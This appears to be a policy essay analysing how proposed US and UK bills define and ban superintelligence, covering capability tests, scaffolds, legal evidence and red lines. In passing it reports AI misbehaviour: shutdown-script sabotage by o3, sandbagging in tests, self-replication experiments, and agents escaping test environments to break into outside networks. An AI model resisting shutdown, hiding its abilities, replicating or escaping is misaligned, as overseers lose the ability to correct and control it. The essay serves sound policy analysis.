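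A legislator could use DeepMind's framework to ban general systems above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which would specify the human comparison group far better than any of the bills does. But the paper doesn't provide a finished test, so somebody would still have to choose the tasks. At the level where a ban on superintelligence would apply, the percentiles also can't distinguish a system slightly better than everyone from the much more capable one that Bostrom and MIRI have in mind. For example, a chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that no human could ever beat both outperform 100% of people.

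Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many co-authors came closer to a test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their scoring on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. The scoring covers ten areas of cognition, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is an AGI by their definition.

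GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it did not keep learning from experience as a person does. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

The overall score would be of limited use to a court applying the Sanders-Casar definition. "Most domains" would mean at least six of the ten, and GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't show that it got full marks in only two. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a crippling weakness, something like amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to weight the domains equally. Above all, the scale ends at the level of a well-educated adult, so it might help to enforce a ban on matching humans but couldn't show how far a system exceeded them.

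### What counts as the system

A model's score depends partly on the software around it, called a scaffold. A scaffold may give the model tools, keep notes for it or divide a long job among several copies. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles with a basic scaffold that examiners use for every company's models, and 95 with one that its developer designed for it. If people typically solve 80, the model is below human level in the first test and above it in the second.

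Testing models with the same basic scaffold, the software built around a model, allows a fair comparison between companies. Lawmakers concerned with danger would have more reason to use the higher score a model gets with a better scaffold, because criminals or careless users would choose the software that worked best. But even a very high score on one kind of puzzle can't establish that a system beats people in most domains.

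A definition therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with a scaffold. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which could mean either. Its definition of superintelligence is more helpful because it covers what the AI can "enable a device or software" to do, so a model could count as superintelligent because of what other software achieves with it. This closes a loophole but creates a problem for developers, since someone else might write a much better scaffold a year after a model's release. The phrase "easily be modified" creates the same problem if installing new software counts as a modification.

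A large enough scaffold makes it hard to say where one system ends. In the research agents case, no single copy of the model is superintelligent, but thousands of copies working together might outperform any human research team. Bostrom would call such a group a collective superintelligence if its overall performance were far enough ahead. A statute that refers to "an AI" might not cover the group, and the company could truthfully say that no single copy met the definition of superintelligence.

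### Capability tests as legal evidence

A model's capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. If the danger comes from releasing AI to the public, testing before release is early enough. S. 2938 follows this approach. The bill covers a developer once it takes steps to begin a large training run, but the prohibition is on releasing the model without taking part in the programme. The developer could therefore keep an untested model on its own computers.

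Testing at that point is too late if a system could escape human control, because it might do so inside the company before the examiners arrived. A realistic test could also increase the danger by giving the system tools and difficult goals. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, which would help if abilities grew gradually, but a low score does not guarantee that the model will still be safe after a few more days of training. Models may also perform below their ability in tests, and S. 2938 classes an AI's concealment of its true capabilities as "scheming behavior".

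The test results would be hard to use in a criminal trial even if nobody tried to distort them. Scores vary from one attempt to the next, the human comparison group is only a sample, and a developer may have trained the model on similar questions. Suppose the law defines superintelligence as exceeding humans in at least six of ten domains. The evidence shows the AI ahead in exactly six, and an expert is 90% sure of each result. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all six results are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, which falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a system that was far ahead of people in nearly every domain, but a safety law is supposed to intervene before a system becomes that capable.

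Scher and colleagues avoid the problem with a legal presumption. Under Article II of their draft, anyone who breaks the agreement's limits on training without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. An inspector would only have to show that the training run was too large, without comparing the model with a person. The agreement would therefore be enforced mostly through these limits, and the definition of superintelligence serves to state its purpose. Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because the drafters don't know where the point of no return is.

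The American bill would also require companies to submit plans to the new department before developing a model and to obtain final approval before releasing it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An official could reject a plan because it was likely to produce superintelligence. That decision would require a forecast and much less proof than a conviction. The regulator would use the comparison with human performance to judge plans, and a jury would consider it only if a company went ahead despite a rejection.

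### The large frontier model and the narrow specialist

The large frontier model is capable across the whole range of cognitive work. It would almost certainly be illegal under the 3 September summary, which only requires a model to match people across a broad range of tasks. Under the 23 September wording, its status depends on which humans it is compared with. It would probably exceed an average adult in most domains but might lose to leading specialists in many of them. It would meet Bostrom's definition only if it was far ahead of people, and MIRI's only if it was far ahead at everything. S. 2938 would class it as superintelligent only if it could also work on its own for long periods and might be able to modify itself past human control. The developer of this model could therefore be guilty of a serious crime under the first draft of a bill but possibly not under the second.

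Any of these definitions that covered the large model would also cover the small, efficient one. This is an advantage over a compute threshold for anyone worried that superintelligence could be built with little compute.

The narrow specialist is legal under every definition in the table. It is superhuman at protein design, but that is a single domain, and it can't even write a letter. A determined prosecutor might divide protein design into dozens of tasks, such as designing enzymes, antibodies and vaccines, and call the result a broad range. The attempt would probably fail, and it would contradict what the sponsors say they want. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. (The specialist's compute could still bring it under the bill's temporary pause.)

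A definition that requires an AI to outperform humans across most domains would exempt specialist systems, including some much more dangerous ones. An AI that was far better than any human at hacking, persuasion and AI research, but mediocre at most other things, would not meet the definition, even though it might be able to take power from people.

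## Defining superintelligence by its power to overcome human authorities

ControlAI's British bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, so an AI that excelled only at hacking, persuasion and AI research could still be illegal. The second of the American bill's two criteria is similar. Drafters who use this kind of definition don't have to choose a human comparison group or a set of tasks, but a court would have to decide whether a system that had never tried to defeat a government could do so.

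### The British and American wording

Section 3 of the British bill has two main requirements. The system must be able to cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", and that ability must come from its capacity to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police as they do their jobs. Section 2 defines AI broadly, including any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

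This wording is attractive because it describes what supporters of a ban fear and leaves nearly all other AI alone. A translation program can't threaten the police, so its developer can be confident that it isn't superintelligence. The definition is narrowed further by requiring that the damage come from overcoming the authorities. Faulty software that blacked out the electricity grid might seriously damage national security, but it wouldn't qualify because it wouldn't have overcome anyone. The narrow specialist would be legal for the same reason, even if a criminal could use it to design a toxin. The definition also relies on a duty that governments already accept. Sobel wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security threat, and counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition that regards it as one.

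Yet section 3 covers more than its supporters usually describe. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool, able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, as Pinsent Masons reported. Section 3 requires none of these traits. An obedient AI could qualify if its owner could use it to defeat the police. The campaigners used a narrower definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". That definition excludes obedient systems and any system that meets only two of the three conditions. The government has rejected a similar shutdown proposal from members of the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office said Britain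 could not "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq (2026).

Two details of section 3 could greatly lower the threshold. "Circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", since a smuggler circumvents the police just by avoiding a patrol. The requirement of serious damage would exclude most trivial cases, but a court would still have to decide how much evasion was enough. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. British courts normally read a plural in a statute as including the singular, so a system that could defeat a police force but not the army might count as superintelligence.

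The American criterion concerns harm on a larger scale. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar referred to AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. The Los Angeles Times report on the bill as introduced uses the phrase "destruction or disempowerment". The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions overthrowing the federal government but not undermining it. If the bill's text matches the press release, dropping "undermining" was sensible, because persuasive criticism can also undermine a government.

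The word "including" remains ambiguous. It could mean that the ability to topple the US government is sufficient by itself, in which case the American test is fairly close to the British one. Or toppling the government could be only an example of how an AI might disempower everyone. That threshold is far higher, because an AI that toppled the government in Washington might leave most of humanity in charge of its own affairs.

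### Acting before the harm

Section 3 of the bill covers a system that *can* cause serious damage, whether or not it has done so, although Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes". The bill's offences also apply to work towards such a system, so the police could in principle arrest a developer before anyone had built one. The bill therefore seems to avoid Hernandez's objection to outcome-based definitions in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, which is that a law that waits for a catastrophe comes too late.

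This answers the objection about timing but leaves a problem of evidence. Hernandez cites European data protection law, which lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export controls, which make it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence. Investigators can check for both violations by examining something that already exists, such as a company's security settings or paperwork, but they can't tell by examining a half-trained model whether it will be able to defeat an army.

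Hernandez also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just within the law, and thinks a ban that developers could avoid 80% of the time would be useless. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits the sale or use of certain manipulative and exploitative systems, but companies may still build them internally, and the usual penalty is a fine. The British bill is stricter because it prohibits development, and individuals who break it could go to prison.

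One commenter on Hernandez's essay doubted that campaigners define AGI by outcome, since most proposals the commenter had seen relied on limits on compute or chips. Hernandez conceded that the original claim was too broad and applied mainly to the language of advocacy. Another commenter argued that a slogan needn't contain the details of a statute. Americans campaigned for an "assault weapons" ban, and the Act then listed models and features. Hernandez accepted this, but wants campaigners to have specifics ready when a legislator asks for them.

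A lawyer working in Tokyo defended vague laws. The lawyer said that Japan's tax authority penalises companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, and that it publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer thought a treaty against "whatever weapons might end humanity" could work if officials enforced it this way. Hernandez replied that companies might move their riskiest projects to countries with looser rules.

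The Japanese example is a good argument for giving a regulator discretion, but a weaker one for defining a crime vaguely. A tax authority can inspect a company's accounts and later correct a mistake with a refund. A developer who misjudges section 3 risks life in prison, and if the authorities wrongly allow a system that the section should prohibit, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

Another suggestion was to reverse the definition, so that the law would treat every system as AGI unless its developer could show that it was incapable of becoming dangerous. A developer might do this by training only on narrow data, such as protein structures, or by obtaining official approval. One critic objected that the same method would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. Another response was that simple exclusions can work, since anything weighing less than a kilogram is too small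 to be a nuclear weapon and no paper book is one. The proposer answered that physicists can measure how much material a bomb needs, while nobody knows the equivalent for AGI. The reversed definition would solve the problem of evidence by putting the burden of proof on developers, which is easier to justify for a licence than for a criminal conviction.

ControlAI's bill contains a partial remedy that works more like regulation. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that it was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. Ignoring the order could lead to two years in prison. Ministers could therefore act on much weaker evidence than a jury would need to convict someone of developing superintelligence.

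### Intention and recklessness

Section 7 covers both intentional and reckless work towards superintelligence, including work that helps someone else develop it. In either case the work itself is the offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a superintelligence had been built.

Under the bill, good intentions and voluntary safety codes are no defence to the intentional offence. They could reduce the sentence, because the judge must consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk, along with the offender's seniority. In a recklessness case, the court must consider extra precautions when deciding guilt, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence from being developed. Removing hacking manuals from the training data might help a defendant, but building a secure facility to contain the finished system would not. ControlAI evidently doesn't want developers to build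 superintelligence and then rely on containing it.

The court must also consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the risk and whether they ignored warnings or test results. Failing to take officially required precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness if the failure was closely connected with the risk. But the bill doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as "substantial". If the possible harm is the loss of human control, one jury might well think that 1% is substantial, while another might require something closer to an even chance.

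Section 9 prohibits intentionally deploying or operating superintelligence. English courts normally presume that a serious crime requires knowledge of the facts that made the act criminal, so a company that carelessly ran a superintelligence, believing it to be an ordinary model, would probably not be guilty under section 9. If the same company had developed the model in Britain, prosecutors could charge it with reckless development instead. But if a foreign company had developed the model entirely abroad and a British customer ran it without checking, they might have no charge to bring. This is a strange gap in a bill about systems that nobody can recall once deployed, and adding recklessness to section 9 would close it.

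Harsh penalties could discourage developers from reporting an accident, so the bill requires ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme for people who had taken prescribed precautions. The scheme would be due within six months of the bill becoming law, but the offences would take effect after three. For up to three months, a developer who discovered something alarming in a model could face a life sentence without knowing whether reporting it would help.

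### Hard cases

Section 3 protects only British authorities, so the British armed forces could legally build an AI that worked solely against one foreign radar system. An AI that could break into almost any network could also disable British ones, so the ban could cover it even if it were built for use against an enemy. The armed forces would have no exemption, because the ban binds the Crown. Some weapons treaties deal with such problems by permitting particular purposes, but section 3 doesn't. It could even cover a fleet of adaptive armed drones able to defeat a police force, although few people would call the fleet superintelligent. The American criterion would exclude the drones unless they could threaten humanity or, on the broader reading, overthrow the US government.

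A swarm of weak agents could overwhelm the authorities even if no single agent could. If one agent can carry out one serious cyberattack a day and the police can investigate 50, a thousand copies would overwhelm them. The definition refers to "a system", which could reasonably include a thousand agents under common control. It would be harder to apply if separate customers had started the agents and the agents had begun to cooperate without instructions. Mondaq reported that in July 2026 a combination of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mondaq's earlier article, OpenAI's agents collaborated in ways their creators hadn't anticipated. If a swarm like that became able to overwhelm the police, prosecutors would have to decide who had developed it: the company that trained the model, the customers who ran the copies, or nobody.

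Other systems are dangerous only when someone gives them access. A model on an isolated computer might be very good at hacking but have no other systems to attack. If "can cause serious damage" refers to the model as installed, its developer could build almost anything without meeting the definition until somebody connected it to a network. If the phrase refers to what the model could do with any access at all, the definition covers far too much, since even a crude program could do terrible damage if a government let it launch missiles. The words "because of its capabilities" help exclude such a program, since the danger comes almost entirely from its access.

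A better rule would consider the access a system could obtain for itself or that someone might plausibly give it, including by accident. Anthropic found in 2026 that some of its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. According to Mondaq, the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. A legal definition that treated isolated models as harmless would have relied on isolation that had already failed.

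The last difficulty concerns a developer who sincerely believes that its system is controllable. If the company knows that the system could overcome the British state but trusts it to obey orders, that trust is probably no defence, because section 3 is about ability. The company has a better argument if it honestly believes that the system lacks that ability, because then it didn't intend to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness, and an honest belief would not protect the company if a reasonable person in the same position would have stopped.

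A jury might find that comparison difficult, because the experts who know most about the risk often continue working. According to Mondaq, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. A prosecutor could use that statement to show that the danger was foreseeable. The defence could reply that informed and conscientious people at leading companies had heard such warnings and continued their work. Hernandez's strict liability would make the developer's beliefs irrelevant. Only the definition would then protect an innocent developer from conviction, so it would have to be much more exact than section 3.

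### Vagueness and legal certainty

The void-for-vagueness doctrine, the American rule against unclear criminal laws, also forbids laws that give police and prosecutors too much freedom to choose their targets. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a serious risk of injury, because judges had to imagine how someone would typically commit each crime and then estimate the danger. By contrast, the Court did not generally consider laws too vague if they applied a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

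The second American criterion has features of both. Prosecutors could present a finished model's test results and records of what it had done, but they would have to ask the jury to imagine the model trying to disempower humanity and judge whether it would succeed. Their case would be weaker still for an unfinished model. Requiring proof of intention or recklessness can make an imprecise law fairer, as the Supreme Court has recognised, because it protects people who break the law by accident. It helps less when the defendant knew every technical fact about the model and the dispute is over whether those facts amount to superintelligence. But a developer who wrote down a plan to overthrow the government with AI would have little chance of persuading a court that the law was unclear.

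The European equivalent comes from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law. The European Court of Human Rights requires laws to be clear enough that a person can foresee what they prohibit, if necessary with legal advice and the help of earlier judgments. The court tolerates fairly general wording. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacies could sell complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. He lost, partly because the court expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their business. The court could be even less sympathetic to AI companies, which employ many lawyers. But no court has decided a case about superintelligence, whereas French courts had already decided many about medicines.

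British judges couldn't strike down the bill if Parliament passed it. Under the Human Rights Act 1998 they would have to interpret it compatibly with the Convention if possible, perhaps by reading "circumvent" narrowly. If that failed, the higher courts could declare it incompatible, but the law would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

Britain has tried defining a forbidden item by its effect. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of substances that can alter a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, apart from exempt items such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Parliament chose this wording because chemists kept inventing drugs that were not on the list of controlled substances. Some early prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, failed in 2017 because doctors also use it as a medicine. The Court of Appeal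 then ruled that gas sold for recreation didn't qualify for the exemption. Prosecutors have won convictions under the definition, but in 2023 the government added nitrous oxide to the older list of drugs banned by name.

British firearms law also became more precise. For decades it covered any "lethal" barrelled weapon, and courts had to decide how powerful an air gun or imitation had to be to count as lethal. In 2017 Parliament defined a lethal barrelled weapon as one that can fire a projectile with more than one joule of energy.

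So courts can work with definitions based on effects, but drugs and guns are much easier cases than superintelligence. A laboratory can test a drug's effect on cells, and people have usually taken the drug already. An examiner can fire a gun at a target. Parliament could also accept the risk of waiting for disputed cases before making the rules more exact. An examiner cannot test an AI by letting it try to defeat the British government, and there is no known measurable threshold for AI like the one-joule threshold for guns.

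*Guardrails for Growth*, a report by Parliament's business committee, lists missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds among ten weaknesses in current British safeguards, according to a summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute, and a separate regulator to enforce their decisions. The law could then still aim to prevent "serious damage to national security", while developers followed more specific rules that officials could revise.

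### The large frontier model and the small efficient model

The large frontier model is competent across the whole range of cognitive work, but that isn't enough to make it superintelligence under section 3. It might give excellent legal advice and still be unable to evade the police, even briefly. A prosecution would be stronger with evidence that the model could break into well-defended government networks, manipulate officials, or keep running after its owner tried to shut it down. Even then, a jury would have to infer from these separate abilities that the model could defeat an organised state.

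A developer could be guilty of recklessness even if everyone agreed that its model was not superintelligent. The charge depends on whether the work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence or helping someone to produce it, so prosecutors could put the developer on trial by arguing that the model had brought superintelligence closer. A definition that seems to exclude most AI can therefore have a much wider effect when the offence includes risky steps towards superintelligence.

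The small efficient model has the same abilities, so section 3 applies to it equally, despite the thousandfold difference in training compute. If the model also needs less computing power to run, it may be harder to contain, because copies could run on more machines.

The bill compares a defendant with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge, expertise and resources. A large company with a safety department and years of test results should recognise dangers that a small university group could reasonably miss. If both went ahead with equally dangerous models, the company might be convicted of recklessness and the university group acquitted.

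## Prohibiting particular functions such as self-improvement and replication

Some drafters ban specific abilities or activities, usually called red lines, because these can be tested. Evaluators routinely test whether an AI can break into a practice network or run an experiment, but nobody can safely test whether one could defeat a government. A court would only have to decide whether a model could do a particular thing, or whether a company had let it do so, and the ban would apply well before anyone built a superintelligence. However, most of the abilities an AI would need to take power are also useful in ordinary products.

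### Red lines from Beijing to Washington

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement containing five red lines at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by altering a copy slightly. The other red lines concerned seeking undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, and consistently misleading designers or regulators about these dangers.

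ControlAI went further that October in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The plan proposed that AI systems should not improve other AI systems, should not be able to break out of their environment, and should not be "unbounded", meaning nobody could predict the limits of their abilities. ControlAI also proposed a cap on general intelligence, so it evidently didn't think a list of functions was enough.

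The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 public figures in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It left governments to choose the limits, but its organisers, who included CeSIA, suggested banning self-replicating AI and any system that people could not immediately switch off. Leaving the details open made the call easier to sign, because signatories did not have to agree on what "self-replicating" meant.

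The Sanders-Casar bill also has a list, but published accounts disagree about its legal effect. The first press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed systems that could subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. Under the summary that Sanders and Casar released the same day, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability. After the bill's introduction, Roll Call reported that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan, citing the official section-by-section summary, described self-modification only as a warning sign. In a press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar claimed that the bill would immediately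 halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans".

The difference matters to a developer whose model turns out to resist being switched off. Under a ban, the company has built an illegal system and its staff could go to prison. If the law only requires removing that behavior, the company has to repair the model. Both accounts of self-modification could be right if the department would monitor models for it and then ban any that showed it.

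Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier bill, S. 2938, is milder. According to the text on congress.wiki, the Energy Secretary would analyse test results on self-replication and automated AI development, among other risks, and recommend standards and licensing rules to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

### What the named functions mean

A ban on AI systems able to subvert a shutdown command would cover every competent programming assistant, because subverting the command can be as simple as editing a script. In a 2025 experiment, the American group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer partway through. The researchers told the model to allow the shutdown, but it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Its tendency to do this against instructions was more worrying than its ability to edit a script. A law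 could prohibit that tendency, but an inspector might not notice it. If a model resists in 7% of runs, an inspector who tries 20 runs has a 23% chance of seeing no resistance.

Researchers have used "self-replication" to describe very different feats. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the red line of self-replication. The team had given software tools to two openly available models, and Meta's model started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. But each model was already running on a computer where it could access its own files, so it didn't have to steal anything or find another machine.

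RepliBench, published in April 2025 by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets a much harder test. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and the model's own weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), starting a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups on the hardest versions. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, and the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication.

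The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success on replication tests at about 60%, up from less than 5% in 2023. The institute used simplified tests and considered replication unlikely in real conditions. Those results are a year old, and developers have released several generations of models since.

A ban on self-replicating AI that used Fudan's definition would have outlawed models that anyone could download in 2024. Under RepliBench's definition, the ban would not clearly have outlawed any model that the institute tested in early 2025. A statute should specify whether the copy has to be outside the owner's control, because models are also copied in routine ways that don't resemble an escape. AI agents often start more copies of the same model to divide up a job, and cloud software starts more whenever customer demand rises.

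Self-improvement is even harder to define. It ranges from a weak sense, in which a model keeps notes on its mistakes and does better next time, to the fullest sense, in which it retrains itself and changes its own weights. The most important case now falls between these, when a model writes code that its developer uses to train a successor. A ban on a model modifying "its own functions" might not cover this, because the successor is a different model. The Beijing wording would cover it, because it includes the creation of more capable systems.

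### Having an ability, using it and training for it

The Beijing scientists opposed systems that are able to copy themselves, but on power-seeking they opposed only actions. For each function, legislators need to choose whether to prohibit the ability or the action, because the two require different evidence. Tests can establish that a system has an ability, activity logs can show whether the system has used it, and training records can show whether a developer set out to create it.

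Banning an ability gives the most protection. A developer can train a model to refuse requests to hack, but a user may trick it into complying, or a thief may copy the weights and remove the refusal training. A ban on use would apply only after the model had done something wrong, which is too late for anyone who accepts the premise that an AI could take over. Banning training for an ability seems fairest, since it punishes developers only for what they chose to do. But it doesn't cover abilities that developers create by accident. For example, a model that gets better at finding software bugs will usually get better at exploiting them too.

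ControlAI's British bill combines all three approaches to some extent. Training a model for a listed skill would be a serious crime under section 7. The presence of such a skill in a model would not itself be an offence, but section 29 would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop an activity or restrict a system if the skill was at or near a level that posed a material risk to national security, even if the developer had broken no law. The order could last six months, and ministers could renew it after explaining their reasons to Parliament. The bill mostly leaves misuse to existing law, such as the Computer Misuse Act 1990, although it would prohibit operating a finished superintelligence.

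### The four skills in the British bill

Under section 5, a precursor skill is a capability whose growth reasonably indicates that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four such skills, which the bill defines.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computers or networks | A tool that finds weaknesses in clients' networks |
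| Manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into seriously harmful actions | A simulated fraudster for training bank staff |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or direct enough assets, credit or income to buy services or other resources | A hedge fund's trading system |
| Developing high-risk technology | Design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security | Software that designs delivery robots |

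The definition of manipulation is the most careful. It requires that the system's persuasive ability not depend much on the kind of action involved, so a program that could only sell one fraudulent investment probably wouldn't count. It also excludes persuading people to express opinions that human rights law protects. The cyberattack definition has no similar limit, and a system that can break into a single badly protected computer has the skill to some degree. The list omits replication and resistance to shutdown, though Sobel emphasised both in the Commons. The bill covers replication indirectly, since an escaping AI would probably need to hack and to pay for computing power.

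The money definition is far too broad. The bill's definition of AI includes trading programs that learn from the market, and these already control assets with little human involvement in each trade. Engineers hired by a London fund to make such a program trade much better would be working towards a material improvement in a precursor skill. Section 7 treats that as facilitating superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. ControlAI presumably didn't intend this result, and a higher threshold than "sufficient to acquire" services would help avoid it.

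The word "independently" is central. Under section 5(4), a system has a skill independently if it can exercise it while human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory". The same applies if people only supply resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the material steps. If a criminal tells a model to break into a company and leaves the rest to it, the model acts independently, because the criminal chose the target but none of the steps. A model also acts independently if a technician mixes chemicals on its instructions, because the technician is only carrying out its plan.

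This test makes the ban less likely to cover a narrow system such as a protein-design model. A biologist who uses the model usually chooses the protein's purpose, reviews the candidates and decides which to make, which amounts to meaningful control. The ban would be more likely to cover the model if someone could simply ask it for a poison and receive a finished design.

The bill's test is what a system can do with minimal human involvement, regardless of what its owner normally allows. If a bank requires a manager to approve every trade but its trading software would perform just as well without that approval, the software still has the skill.

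### Whether an ordinary release would trigger the presumption

The presumption of substantial risk in Section 8(2) matters most to developers who never tried to develop a prohibited skill. It applies if their work resulted in a material improvement in one, or was merely "materially connected with" it.

An ordinary release from a leading company would almost certainly meet this condition because of its hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 report found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, compared with roughly 10% in early 2024. Narayan later told Parliament that the length of tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, the tasks become about 1.5 times longer in three months and 2.3 times longer in six. An expert could hardly call either increase trivial.

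Companies well behind the leaders would have the same problem. If a start-up's new model is much better at hacking than its last one, the start-up has materially improved the skill, even if rivals offered the same ability a year ago. Section 13 defines a material improvement as a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity", which leaves the baseline unclear. A model trained from scratch has no earlier capacity, so any hacking skill could count as an increase from zero. That definition applies only to section 13, which deals with precautions. The bill does not define "material" for the offences that carry life sentences.

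A better rule would compare each new model with the best one already available. But if the baseline moved with every release, companies could advance in steps too small to be prohibited. Fifteen successive improvements of 5% would double a model's score. Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this, and Parliament would have to decide when to reset that date.

It is also unclear whether a defendant could rebut the presumption. The next subsection, on failure to take official precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but section 8(2) has no such words. A court that took the difference seriously might refuse to hear evidence that a modest improvement in hacking posed no real risk of superintelligence. British judges would probably resist this reading because the Human Rights Act protects the presumption of innocence. They have sometimes interpreted similar provisions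 as requiring a defendant only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution must then disprove.

If the presumption applies to nearly every new general model, a jury can learn little from it about a particular defendant. It would mainly relieve prosecutors of having to prove that AI development is dangerous. They would still have to argue about how the defendant behaved.

Section 13 gives developers a partial guide to acceptable conduct. Ministers would have to make rules requiring developers to filter training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that builds a precursor skill. Developers would also have to manage other abilities that might transfer to a precursor skill, including ordinary programming, which overlaps with hacking. Before making the rules, ministers would have to explain to Parliament which threats the rules address and why they restrict no more than necessary, then review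 that assessment at least every six months. At the current rate, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would more than double between six-monthly reviews.

Anyone who broke the rules without a reasonable excuse would face a fine set by ministers. A company that followed the rules could still be prosecuted. For example, a defensive security company could filter its data carefully and still commit the main offence if it set out to make its model better at breaking into networks, because good intentions would be no defence.

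### Automated AI research

Section 6 bans an objective instead of a skill. It defines automated AI research and development as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to do a substantial amount of AI research. Intentionally pursuing this objective is an offence under section 14. Prosecutors could also use section 7, which treats the same activity as facilitating superintelligence.

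Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the exact figure should be treated with caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and the British offences apply only to activities in the UK. If it did the same work in London, section 6 would apply roughly as follows.

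| Requirement | Does the work meet it? |
|---|---|
| The objective is to enable AI systems to do AI research | Probably, since the company gives Claude the leading role deliberately |
| They do it "to a substantial extent" | Arguably; 26% is a large share, but the bill sets no percentage |
| The work includes activities such as forming hypotheses, designing or training AI, generating data or designing AI chips | Almost certainly |
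| The AI determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods | Almost certainly, where Claude leads |
| No person specified or approved these before each material stage | It depends on how the supervision works |

Whether the work is legal depends on the last requirement. If an employee approves each experiment before Claude starts it, the work is probably legal. If Claude chooses and runs experiments overnight and an employee reads the results in the morning, the work is supervised but not approved in advance, so it is probably illegal. The 26% could include both kinds of work. Some of the remaining 74% could also be illegal, because an AI can meet the fourth requirement by influencing the methods, even if it doesn't lead the work.

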